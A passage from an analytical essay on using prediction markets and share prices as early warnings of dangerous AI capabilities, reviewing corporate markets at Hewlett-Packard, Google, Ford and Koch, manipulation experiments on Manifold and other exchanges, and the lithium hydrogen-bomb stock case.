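Thin markets are another source of false alarms. In Kalshi's weather markets, nobody has inside knowledge of tomorrow's temperature, but traders all see the same forecast and often buy together. These markets resolved Yes 39.7% of the time after heavy one-sided buying of Yes and 65.8% of the time after heavy buying of No, so following the crowd was worse than ignoring it. Purchases that turned out wrong moved prices almost four times as far in the thinnest third of these markets as in the busiest third. Traders in a small AI contract also share public signals, such as a leaderboard entry or a rumour on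 X, and could push the price just as far without any inside knowledge.

How well the Kalshi arrangement would work for an AI contract therefore depends on who wants to trade it. A contract on the next GPT release attracts enthusiasts who expect it soon and overpay for Yes, so an insider has people to trade against. A contract on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of hacking ability would attract fewer enthusiasts, and a larger share of its buyers might work in the field. Without a sponsor to cover their losses, market makers would have good reason to offer only a few dollars' worth of contracts at a time. An insider's order could then move the displayed price a long way but would earn her almost nothing.

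## Small markets inside companies

A company can run a prediction market for its own staff and cover the costs, so the market doesn't need a market maker who earns a profit. All the traders are employees with permission to bet. These markets are the closest test of how well a few informed people can set a price, although most of them covered sales and deadlines rather than company secrets.

### Hewlett-Packard's sales forecasts

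Between 1996 and 1999, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard ran markets on 12 questions, most of them about a product's monthly sales three months ahead. *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes how they worked. The organisers divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and issued shares in each. Shares in the correct range paid $1 and the rest paid nothing. Most traders came from marketing and finance. About five researchers from the company's laboratories, who knew little about the products, joined to give the others someone to trade with. Between 7 and 26 people traded on each question for about a week, using cash and shares the organisers gave them.

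The company also had official forecasts for eight of the questions, and the market came closer in six. Market forecasts taken from the second half of trading missed by 19.8% on average, compared with 22.0% for the official forecasts. In all eight cases, prices correctly indicated whether sales would be above or below the official figure. Someone guessing would get all eight right one time in 256 if the cases were independent, but six of them came from two rounds of trading. The official forecasts were also at a disadvantage because Hewlett-Packard used them to set quotas and pay.

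The markets did much less about the biggest surprises. In four cases the official forecast was wrong by 28% or more.

| Product and date of forecast | Actual sales | Official forecast | Market forecast | Share of the official error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, January 1997 | 1,152 | 1,838 | 1,794 | 6% |
| D, May 1997 | 2,210 | 1,501 | 1,512 | 2% |
| B, May 1997 | 128 | 90 | 97 | 17% |
| E, June 1997 | 166 | 119 | 125 | 12% |

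The traders had not seen the official forecasts, so they probably made the same mistakes as the forecasters because they relied on the same evidence. Pooling what employees know helps only if at least one of them knows something the forecasters missed.

### Google, Ford and Koch

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied three larger programmes. Google let all its employees trade, mainly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford asked staff in marketing, engineering and design about weekly sales of six models and about which new car features focus groups would like. Koch Industries, which makes basic materials, asked a hand-picked group about the economy, commodity prices and politics. Google's traders bet against each other, while those at Ford and Koch bet against Hanson's automated market maker.

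| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–07 | 2010 | 2008–13 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades per question | 262 | 62 | 9 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Public praise for the best traders |
| Mean squared error, compared with experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

A 26% reduction in mean squared error means the typical error is about 14% smaller. Ford's result is the most meaningful, because the company plans production around its experts' forecasts. But it comes from only 78 forecasts, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the "experts" were the people who chose the ranges or thresholds for the questions, and they may have put less effort into this than Ford's experts put into their forecasts.

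Koch's markets had 57 traders and about nine trades per question, yet their prices showed almost no bias, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a small market. However, nobody at Koch had inside information about inflation or the next election, so the markets tested judgment rather than access to secrets. Markets on whether scientific experiments will replicate, which *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) lists among the uses of prediction markets, also test judgment, because traders can study the original experiment but nobody has yet seen the result of the repeat.

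Google employees bet on their company's work at prices that were too optimistic. For contracts on whether a project would finish on time, Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that a Yes contract priced at 50 cents was worth only about 25 cents. New employees were especially optimistic. A 2% rise in Google's share price also briefly added 3 to 4 cents to the price of contracts on good outcomes.

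This optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years the study covers. Traders with good records bet against it, and traders who did badly were more likely to stop trading. A lab that opened its first market shortly before training a dangerous model would have to rely on the less accurate early prices.

The people closest to a project did not forecast it best. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades, tended to bet on good outcomes, and did not profit systematically. Programmers and staff at Google's two largest offices did better and tended to bet against the market's biases. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so information or moods may have spread between them.

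An AI researcher who has seen a model break into a test network knows that it happened, so optimism is less likely to mislead her about it than to mislead a programmer guessing whether her team will meet a deadline. But many questions about capabilities still require judgment, such as what the next round of training will add. For those questions, a lab would need colleagues without a stake in the project to correct the price, and secrecy might keep them out of the market.

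### When a poll beats a market

With very few traders, a market may not be the best way to combine what they know. *Prediction Markets* (Healy and colleagues, 2010) reports laboratory experiments that compared ordinary trading among small groups with three other methods. When the information was complex, an iterated poll, also called the Delphi method, gave better results than the market. In this poll, people give their forecasts, see the group's answers and then revise their own.

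Evidence about a dangerous capability is often complex in this way. One employee may know how well a model did on a hacking test, while another knows that the testers gave it hints. If the second employee sees only a rising price, she can't tell whether the buyers have allowed for the hints. An iterated poll lets her revise her forecast after seeing the others' forecasts, and the poll would help more if people also gave their reasons.

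### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Data from the public exchanges suggest that heavy trading improves accuracy less than one might expect. Le used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to study calibration, or whether events priced at 70 cents, for example, happen 70% of the time. Prices for political contracts were too close to 50 cents on both exchanges. One that traded at 70 cents on Kalshi a few days before it closed had about an 83% chance of paying out.

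Polymarket had more than nine times as many political trades as Kalshi, but its prices were only slightly better calibrated. Le's estimates, averaged over trades made at least three hours before closing, imply that a 70-cent price meant about a 77% chance on Polymarket and 80% on Kalshi. Larger bets didn't help either. On Kalshi, a 70-cent price meant about a 73% chance for single-contract trades and 81% for trades of more than 100 contracts. The gap on Polymarket could be due to chance. These percentages all leave out Le's separate adjustment for a general lean towards Yes or No.

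The Asterisk essay compared volume with accuracy, using contracts from both exchanges. Higher-volume contracts were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample of potentially useful contracts, but shorter contracts showed no significant relationship. One explanation the essay offers is that popular topics attract poorly informed bettors first and experts take time to arrive. On Polymarket, heavier trading also did not bring earlier warning of the conflicts.

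Apart from that finding on conflicts, all these results measure calibration or average error, not how often a market predicts a rare event. Le leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95, so the study doesn't cover long shots like the 3-cent contract on Germany's COVID cases. Its comparison of subjects also doesn't include technology launches.

At Google and Koch, outcomes priced below 20 cents happened slightly more often than their prices implied, though the difference was especially small at Koch. A staff market might therefore slightly underprice unlikely outcomes, whereas Kalshi's bettors tend to overpay for them.

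### Why companies closed their markets

Companies closed these markets even though the forecasts were accurate. When the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that corporate prediction markets work well, Robin Hanson replied that this depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued theirs. Information Transfer Economics' *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) relays the exchange.

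Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a famous failure, though they cannot name it. These cases are the best evidence that a staff market can warn of serious trouble, but nobody has counted how often such markets forecast problems that never happened.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest several motives. Executives may not want anyone to judge a project before it is finished. They may already know about its problems and want to keep staff hopeful. A forecast of failure can also count as inside information, so the company might have to disclose it to shareholders or stop employees from trading its shares.

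Google's managers reacted better at least once. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily that it would fail again. An executive told the staff he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", then explained how the hiring plan had changed. Google filled the post that quarter.

Low participation was another problem. Trading takes time away from an employee's job, and the prizes were small. Ford's traders made about ten trades each. Hewlett-Packard struggled with scheduling conflicts, and its last market had only seven active traders. A third of Google's questions were just for fun, to draw people in.

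A market is also easy to close if no decision depends on its price. Hewlett-Packard already had official forecasts tied to quotas and pay, and the market reduced the average error by only about two percentage points. Ford, by contrast, used its market to assess car features, and said the trading had helped it decide against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum. Asterisk observes that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with little effect on institutions. A lab that wanted its market to last could tie a decision to the price, such as running an extra round of safety tests whenever a contract on a dangerous capability passes 20 cents.

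### What AI companies have tried

At least two leading AI developers have built internal markets. The Asterisk essay's author created Google's current one in 2020, and *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) also mentions a new market there. *Prediction markets*, a newsletter article by Kubinec from late 2025, relays a report that employees at both Google and Anthropic can bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project.

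That example concerns a deadline, not a capability, and there are no known public figures on how accurate either market has been. Even a market on deadlines could be sensitive, because any employee who sees that colleagues give a model a 90% chance of being ready by Friday has information that would be valuable on Polymarket.

### A capability market for a lab's own staff

Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* calls for public contracts on benchmarks and capability thresholds, because Polymarket's questions about which company has the best model are too coarse. A lab could offer such contracts to its employees, for example on the "Critical" cyber threshold. It could cover the market maker's losses and publish the prices or send them to a regulator.

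An internal market would cost far less than paying for leaks, because employees would have permission to trade. The researcher in the earlier example would no longer be risking $2.4 million, so a much smaller reward may be enough to get her to trade. Under Hanson's rule with b at $1,000, she would earn about $2,900 if she moved the price from 5% to 95% and was right. The company could lose at most about $3,000 on each contract that starts at 5%, or $60,000 on twenty of them. Employees could also suggest questions about abilities that nobody outside the company has thought of.

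A regulator could learn a lot by comparing the market price with the company's official assessment. Suppose a lab reports a 5% chance that its next model will cross a threshold, but its employees trade a contract on that outcome at 20 cents on the dollar. Hewlett-Packard's experience suggests that the official figure is more likely to be too low than too high, and that both figures could be far off. The regulator would have good reason to ask for the test records.

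The company would still have an incentive to avoid awkward questions. Google's markets covered over 60% of its quarterly goals, but left out some that were too confidential and those that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A lab might leave out dangerous capabilities for the same reasons. A regulator could require certain questions and forbid the company to close a market early. These rules would not help with a capability that only a few employees have noticed, unless they felt safe proposing a question about it.

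Employees might also worry that their bets would anger their managers. Hewlett-Packard's traders appeared under ID numbers, and the trading ran on a server at the California Institute of Technology. A regulator or university could likewise host a lab's market and keep traders' names from the lab. This protection would be weak in a group of seven, where a manager could probably guess who was betting on bad news.

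Optimism could be harder to deal with. If crossing a safety threshold would delay a launch, the people building the model have reasons to hope, and to bet, that the model won't cross it. Google's less involved employees helped correct this kind of bias, but a lab may not want thousands of people to see prices about a secret model. It could instead admit a few dozen cleared employees from other teams. Koch's results suggest that a group of that size can produce good prices, at least on questions where nobody has a personal stake.

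The prices would be sensitive. Employees who saw them could use them to trade on public prediction markets or in the company's shares, and a listed company might have to consider whether a sudden jump was news it should disclose to shareholders. Publishing the prices immediately would give everyone the same information, but it would also reveal to competitors what the company expects to achieve. The company might also welcome a high price as advertising. Sending prices privately to a regulator would avoid most of these problems, but the public would get no direct warning. Publishing them after, say, 90 days would at least let outsiders check whether the regulator had ignored a signal.

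Corruption is less of a danger than on a public exchange, since $2,900 would do little to tempt someone on a researcher's salary. The lab could still bar the people who run the tests from trading and let them report their findings directly to the regulator.

Market prices could be useful even to a regulator that can demand test results, because employees can forecast a result before anyone runs the test and can express doubts that their managers leave out of the official report. An anonymous iterated poll could collect the same forecasts and doubts without a market maker. Given Healy and colleagues' results, the poll may also be more accurate than a market when each employee holds only part of the evidence.

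A market still works better than a poll when only one person knows the answer, because she can move the price by herself but would barely change the poll's median. A lab could run both cheaply, and a price far above the poll's median would suggest that someone knows something the others don't.

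## Attempts to manipulate prices

A high price on a contract about a dangerous capability may come from trades by an employee who knows something, or by someone who wants a regulator to believe the capability is likely. Price manipulation is trading to change a price rather than to profit from the outcome. An investor who has bet against a company's shares could try to make its next model look dangerous, and the company could try to make it look harmless. Most earlier studies concluded that such attempts fail quickly, because traders who know better can profit by correcting a false price. The largest experiment on the question found that other traders correct false prices, but slowly and only in part.

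### Random bets on 817 markets

For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They bet mana, Manifold's play money, which users could turn into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. In each of 817 yes/no markets, they randomly chose to buy Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy No until it fell by 5, or do nothing. They skipped markets with fewer than ten traders and any where moving the price that far would have cost more than 200 mana ($2).

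When real manipulators trade, nobody knows where the price would have gone without them. The random choice solves this problem because, without the bets, average prices in the Yes and No groups would have moved alike. Any lasting gap between the groups therefore comes from the bets.

| Time since the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| First hourly reading | Just under 10 points | Almost none |
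| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

About three quarters of each push remained in the price a week later. The 60-day figure is less certain because prices had moved for many other reasons by then, and the true gap could have been from about 3 to 8 points.

In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders leave part of a false price in place for two reasons. They dislike risk, so each will stake only a limited amount against a price she thinks is wrong. In simulations, 11 such traders undid only about 40% of a push, however long they had. Traders may also treat the price as evidence. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 50% chance and sees the price rise to 55. If she gives the price a weight of 40%, her estimate rises to 52%, and she has no reason to push the price below that. If every trader gave the price a weight of 100%, none would push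 it back.

The use of play money does not seem to explain the result. In late 2024 Manifold opened markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them, pushing each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. On every day they recorded, prices were higher where they had bet on Yes than where they had bet on No. Among markets where somebody had traded in the previous day, traders undid about 43% of the push with real money and 51% with play money.

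### How an AI contract would hold up

Some kinds of market resisted manipulation better than others. For the main experiment, the table shows how much of the manipulated price change other traders had reversed after a week.

| Feature of the market | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the past day | 51% | 19% |
| Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
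| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

All four differences go in the direction the model predicts, but only the first is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the last could easily be due to chance.

A typical capability contract has little recent trading. On one day in April 2026, trading in the contract on an Olympiad gold medal totaled $1.82. That contract had 99 traders by June, compared with an average of 27 per market in the experiment. But having more traders gives only limited protection against manipulation. In the quarter of the experiment's markets with the most traders, which averaged 56, other traders reversed only 37% of the manipulated price change within a week.

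Outside forecasts can help traders correct manipulated prices, but they can also lead traders to erase an insider's signal. Metaculus has many questions on AI, and a trader who sees a sudden jump in a market's price can check it against the forecast there. In November 2026, though, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035. Traders who trusted that date would have sold to an insider who was buying Yes, and pushed the price back down. Rasooly and Rozzi found that their small bets on Manifold had lasting effects on prices. Other traders couldn't distinguish these bets from a cautious insider's, which suggests that an insider's bet could also have a lasting effect. If traders reversed every unexplained purchase, they would remove the effects of insiders' bets along with those of manipulation.

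Many of the 817 markets were about AI, and these are the only AI markets whose prices anyone is known to have distorted on purpose. The comparisons do not separate them from the other markets.

Moving a price costs far more on Polymarket than on Manifold, though technology contracts are among the cheapest to move on Polymarket. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used 173.7 million trades to estimate how much one-sided buying accompanied a five-point price change. Among contracts with a detectable effect, the median was $21,773 overall, $8,144 for technology and $110,183 for sports. A manipulator can resell the contracts he buys, so these sums do not measure his loss.

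Ibrahim and Zaki also found that journalists quoted a market's odds within a week of only 1.4% of these sharp moves. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point move cost about $5,200 and led to a citation 0.55% of the time. In the most prominent fifth, it cost about $57,000 and led to a citation 6.93% of the time. Dividing the cost by the citation rate gives an expected cost of $0.7 million to $1.0 million per quoted move at every level of prominence. Obscurity therefore protects the public from cheap manipulation, because hardly anyone repeats the odds. It would not protect a safety agency that watched obscure AI contracts every day, because the agency would see the false price directly.

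### Why older attempts faded

Earlier manipulators had less success. For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. His bets visibly moved the odds, but some bettors bet the same way while others bet against him, and the net effect was close to zero.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines more than a century of attempts to manipulate election markets. On 15 October 2004, a single trader's sales on the exchange TradeSports cut the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in a few minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, its effect was no longer statistically detectable. A slower attack the month before cut the price by 13 points, and the effect lasted about 45 minutes after the selling stopped.

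Rhode and Strumpf also collected newspaper reports on New York's election betting from 1880 to 1944, when party officials bet openly and gamblers could wager more on a presidential race than the campaigns spent. In 19 episodes, somebody accused a party of rigging the odds. Prices mostly returned to their earlier range within days. But when state and city races are included, a Democrat's odds were still somewhat high five days after an alleged attempt to raise them, which suggests that the effects of manipulation lasted longer in the smaller markets.

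Their own experiment is the closest precedent for Rasooly and Rozzi's. In 2000, one of them made 11 rounds of random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic exchange with low betting limits. He traded late in the evening, when few people could check for news. The bets totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. Prices of the contracts he bought rose by about 4% in half an hour. Other traders undid half of the rise within two hours and all of it within twelve.

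Laboratory tests had similar results. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes an experiment that Robin Hanson and two colleagues published in 2006. Half of the traders knew one value that an asset would not have, and the other half knew a different one, so together they could work out the true value. Some traders also received a bonus for a high price and tried to push it up. The others expected this and adjusted their trading, and the price was as accurate as it was without the bonuses.

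These results conflict less than they seem to. A fall of 44 points with no news is plainly a mistake or manipulation, whereas a rise from 50 to 55 could have many explanations. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of much larger pushes would have been less persistent for the same reason. Bettors on a presidential race or a horse can also judge the price against polls or past form, and the laboratory traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price. Traders on Manifold had no reason to suspect the bets.

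The experiments also differed in size. With 11 rounds of bets, Rhode and Strumpf could hardly have detected a shift of one or two points that lasted for weeks, but the 817 Manifold markets were enough to detect one. In all these respects, a contract on an unannounced AI capability is closer to the Manifold markets than to a presidential election.

### Do manipulators attract informed traders?

Hanson thinks manipulators make prices more accurate. His blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* describes them as essentially noise traders, whose losses become profits for anyone who knows more. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator to a version of Kyle's model. If other traders are unsure what price he wants, they correct for the push they expect from him on average, so that average push has no effect on the price. When he is less predictable,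 informed traders can earn more and the price can become more accurate.

By Kyle's formula, an insider's expected profit rises from $250 to about $2,500 if a manipulator's unpredictable orders make the quiet market described earlier about as noisy as the busy one. This alone does not make the price more accurate, because the extra orders also hide her trades better. Accuracy improves only if the larger profit draws in people who would otherwise have stayed out, or pays for research that nobody would otherwise have done.

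The argument is convincing for an election, where anyone can commission a poll. It is weaker for a secret inside an AI company, because outsiders cannot research the secret and employees who know it risk their jobs by trading. The researcher with $2.4 million to lose would not be tempted to trade for a $2,500 profit.

Outside traders are better at correcting a price that has been pushed too high than one that has been pushed too low. Most contracts on dramatic events resolve No, so an outsider who sees an unexplained jump can sell with fair confidence. If a developer pushes the price down, outsiders have no such reason to buy, and only the developer's employees know that the price is wrong.

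Deck and colleagues tested the kind of manipulator who should worry a safety agency most. Eight traders each received a hint about whether an asset was worth 100 or 0, and each hint had a two-in-three chance of being right. Other participants watched the trading and bet on which value was correct. One version of the experiment usually included a manipulator, who knew the true value and started with a third of all the money. His pay depended only on how much the onlookers bet on the wrong value.

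Without a manipulator, average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from all the hints combined. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so onlookers could learn practically nothing from the prices. Deck and colleagues ran each version with only one group of traders, so this is thin evidence. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, the manipulators also wanted to deceive onlookers but had to bear their own trading losses, and they failed. This suggests that bearing the losses made the difference. A developer with a dangerous model resembles the manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiment, because it knows the truth and a trading loss is trivial next to its other interests.

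One trader may have tried to manipulate prices on Intrade, an exchange that took bets on the 2012 US presidential election. Two economists, Rothschild and Sethi, had access to the records of every account for their paper *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2015). PBS reported that in the period they studied, the trader placed a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney and lost almost $4 million. According to Business Insider, they considered three explanations: the trader believed Romney was underpriced, was hedging a bet held elsewhere, or wanted to distort the price. They leaned towards the third. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the attempt "modestly successful", although Intrade's forecasts were still accurate overall.

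*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024, temporarily raising Trump's odds. Trump won, so the bets paid out. Before each election, an outsider would have seen a very large buyer on one side who might know something, be mistaken, or want to influence others.

Suspicion of manipulation can also make a market less useful. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had laboratory participants act as managers who could base decisions on a market price. When the managers suspected that somebody might be manipulating the price, they made too little use of it and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating it. A developer who wanted a regulator to ignore an AI contract might only need to remind the regulator that anyone can buy the contract and could be trying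 to move its price.

### What a false price costs

Under Hanson's scoring rule, a manipulator can work out his loss in advance. In the table, b is $10,000 and he keeps his shares until the contract resolves.

| What he does | What is true | His loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the price from 5% to 50% | Nothing is coming | $6,400 |
| Lowers the price from 50% to 5% | The event is coming | $23,000 |

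In both cases the manipulator buys about 29,400 shares that turn out to be worthless. He pays an average of 22 cents for Yes shares to raise a false alarm and 78 cents for No shares to hide a real danger, so hiding a danger costs over three times as much as inventing one.

He can lose much less by selling early. If he raises the price to 50%, nobody else trades, and he sells everything a week later, he gets all his money back, because under the rule he sells at the same prices he paid. If other traders reverse a quarter of the increase during that week, as they did on Manifold, he loses about $1,800, and for that week the market shows a serious danger that does not exist.

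Manipulation becomes expensive when someone trades against it. If an employee who knows the truth raises the price to 50% every time her company pushes it down to 5%, each round costs the company $23,000 and earns her the same amount. After twelve rounds she has made about $276,000, which is enough to justify a 10% chance of getting caught. Hanson's argument then holds, because the manipulator is paying an insider to correct the price. However, the company would soon realise that somebody inside was betting against it, and it could search its access logs.

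The possible gains are far larger than these losses. Suppose an investor has bet $50 million against a company's shares. If a false alarm lowers the shares by 2%, he makes $1 million. A rival might profit more slowly, if the alarm made regulators delay a competing launch. The developer has the most to gain from a falsely low price. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, avoiding a week's delay is worth $35 million. The sponsor would have to set b at about $15 million to make suppressing the price cost that much, and could then lose about $46 million on a contract that starts at 5%.

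The TradeSports attack shows that manipulating a market can buy publicity for less than advertising would cost. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the trader put up about $20,000 and would have lost a little over a tenth of it by buying the contracts back immediately. Although the price recovered in minutes, The Wall Street Journal covered the drop, and a full-page advertisement in that newspaper cost $200,000.

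An agency would be harder to fool than a newspaper's readers, because it could compare the prices of related contracts. In Iowa, one contract paid according to a candidate's share of the vote and another according to who won the vote. When Rhode and Strumpf traded only one of them, the price of the other barely moved, although real news should have moved both. Contracts on the same AI capability with different deadlines allow the same check, since evidence that the capability exists should raise several of their prices together.

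In Deck and colleagues' experiment, open offers (bids and asks that nobody had yet accepted) still carried information when the prices of completed trades did not. But a manipulator who knows this can post false offers and withdraw them before anyone accepts. New York newspapers accused politicians of doing this and called it bluffing.

### Wash trades, disputed payouts and changed outcomes

Traders can also corrupt a market without trying to hold its price at a false level. In wash trading, the same person or a group of partners takes both sides of a trade. Nothing really changes hands, but the market looks busier, and they can set the last price wherever they like. New York newspapers accused political operatives of wash bets, which confederates made at false odds for publicity. Rhode and Strumpf counted 27 accusations of wash bets and bluffs, mostly bluffs, and found little or no effect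 on the odds.

There is no known case of wash trading in an AI contract, but it could still mislead an agency that judged contracts by their volume. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, recent trading was the best sign that a market was resistant to manipulation. Someone with two wallets could fake that activity by trading with themselves, for little more than the exchange's fees.

Traders can also dispute how a contract should resolve. Yes shares in the Polymarket contract on US forces entering Iran apparently became almost worthless because of doubts about a rescue operation, but the contract then resolved Yes. Anyone who could influence the ruling therefore had a reason to buy Yes shares. AI contracts have also had disputes, including one about the 2024 Olympiad's problems, which Paul Christiano settled on Manifold. Nobody is known to have bribed or pressured a judge in such a dispute.

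A developer would not need to bribe anyone, because it often writes the evidence used to settle contracts. In August 2026 OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it confirmed this on 1 September. A contract that required confirmation by 31 August would have paid No, while one that accepted the weaker statement would have paid Yes. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose its words with any contract in mind, but a company that had bet on such a contract could time its statement to profit.

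The most direct method is to change the outcome, and the best-documented case involves Bitcoin. In February 2026, Polymarket launched contracts on whether Bitcoin would be worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that, after the launch, bursts of Bitcoin trading began on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds of these windows. Net buying or selling in those seconds rose by about 50%. When the result was still close to even, about a quarter of the price change reversed within ten seconds, which would not happen if the traders had been reacting to real news.

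Dai and colleagues selected the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. When Polymarket's traders gave one side at least a 90% chance just before the end of a window, that side normally lost 1% of the time. In the selected windows, it lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it. They attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 wallets, and most of the money came from small traders.

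In August, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price. The average soon covered the last 60 seconds, so ten seconds of heavy buying moved the result only a sixth as far. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected wallets made $7.4 million in the manipulated windows, compared with $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose the wallets for their earlier profits, which were partly due to luck. Stronger evidence that the change worked is that late bursts of trading largely disappeared, and the remaining ones no longer changed who won.

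Macey and Enriques see this as the main danger. They argue that manipulation through trading alone usually defeats itself, that spreading false information is ordinary fraud, and that exchanges should concentrate on contracts whose outcomes traders can influence. Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that they underestimate the risk from trading in small markets. False or exaggerated information may also deserve more attention, because an anonymous post about a code-named model can move a release contract without its author risking any money on the exchange.

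The Bitcoin remedy would suit some AI contracts. The contract on the Arena's mathematics ranking depended on the scores at noon on a single day, so a developer's supporters could have concentrated their votes just before then. Averaging the scores over the final month would make that far less effective.

Because a release date is a single value rather than an average, a small shift can decide a contract. GPT-5.2 came out two days after the leaked date, and those two days decided a contract with $737,000 in volume. Nothing suggests that anyone moved the date because of a bet, and no such case is known for any AI contract. But developers often postpone launches by a few days for technical reasons, so an outsider could not recognise a postponement that a bettor had arranged.

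## Share prices, filings, evaluators and leaks as other sources of warning

A safety agency has reason to watch a prediction market only if it can't learn the same things more easily elsewhere. People have been looking for secrets in stock prices for much longer, and one of the best-known secrets they found there was about the design of the hydrogen bomb.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, wanted to know which metal went into the new bomb. His colleague Herman Kahn refused to tell him. Alchian looked up the companies that produced the most likely metals and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply. He circulated a paper naming lithium, and the head of RAND made him withdraw it.

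The paper is lost, but Newhard (2014) rebuilt the study in *The stock market speaks*, using prices from The Wall Street Journal. Castle Bravo, the first American test of a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb, took place on 1 March 1954. The returns below come from Newhard's prices.

| Company | Metal | Two months before the test | Ten months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | +73% | +224% |
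| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | +10% | +49% |
| American Smelting | Thallium | +2% | +57% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | −12% | +84% |
| Dow Jones average | | +5% | +36% |

Alchian's memory doesn't match these prices. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, and said he wrote the paper in January. But the shares ended 1953 at $5.125, slightly below where they had started the year, and first passed $13 three weeks after the test. In early January he would have seen only a partial recovery from September's low of $3.50, so he probably wrote the paper later than he remembered, when the evidence was stronger. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) repeated the analysis with more rigorous tests and confirmed the finding, although the results depend somewhat on which months serve as the baseline.

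The secret could reach the share price because the government had to buy lithium. The Atomic Energy Commission decided in June 1951 to produce lithium fuel, and by August 1953 the Los Alamos laboratory was preparing to test it. Anyone who knew this could expect a small lithium producer to receive large orders. Lithium Corporation's sales doubled from 1954 to 1955 and doubled again the next year. Shareholders profited from those sales whether or not the government ever admitted what was in the bomb, so nobody had to write a contract on that question or decide how it resolved.

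Newhard thinks the rise before the test points to inside information, but a clever outsider could have made the same bet from public information. In 1952 Popular Science had called lithium "the H Bomb metal", though it admitted that lithium's use inside the bomb was speculation. On 8 January 1954 the Commission announced that it was moving people and materials to the Pacific for more tests, and the shares gained 49% that month.

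Alchian also started with a question and a short list of possible answers. He already knew that the United States was building the bomb. Share prices helped him choose among four metals, but he could not have learned from those prices that the bomb existed, or that Castle Bravo would explode with two and a half times the expected force.

### Chip, power and cloud shares

Newhard left Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont out of the study because they were so large and diversified that one metal could hardly affect their shares. AI's main suppliers have the same drawback. A $50 million order doubles the sales of a company that sells $50 million a year, but adds only 0.025% to the sales of a chipmaker that sells $200 billion.

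Orders for chips and electricity also come too early to reveal more than a little about what a model will be able to do, because developers place them long before training it. A surge in orders is good evidence that somebody plans a bigger model, but developers often announce their orders, and outsiders usually know about the plan already. A capability that comes from a better training method may need no extra hardware. Cloud companies might notice a developer suddenly running far more copies of a model, but they have many customers and would report only the combined total.

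The closest match to Lithium Corporation would be a small publicly traded company that sells something only one kind of capability requires, such as equipment for testing a model's biological designs. An agency could list such companies, though many specialised suppliers are not publicly traded.

It could also watch the companies that a dangerous capability would hurt, but their shares might move either way. If a model could break common encryption, it would make some security products useless and create demand for replacements. Some cybersecurity shares rose on 3 December 2026, during a scare about AI and encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

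### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

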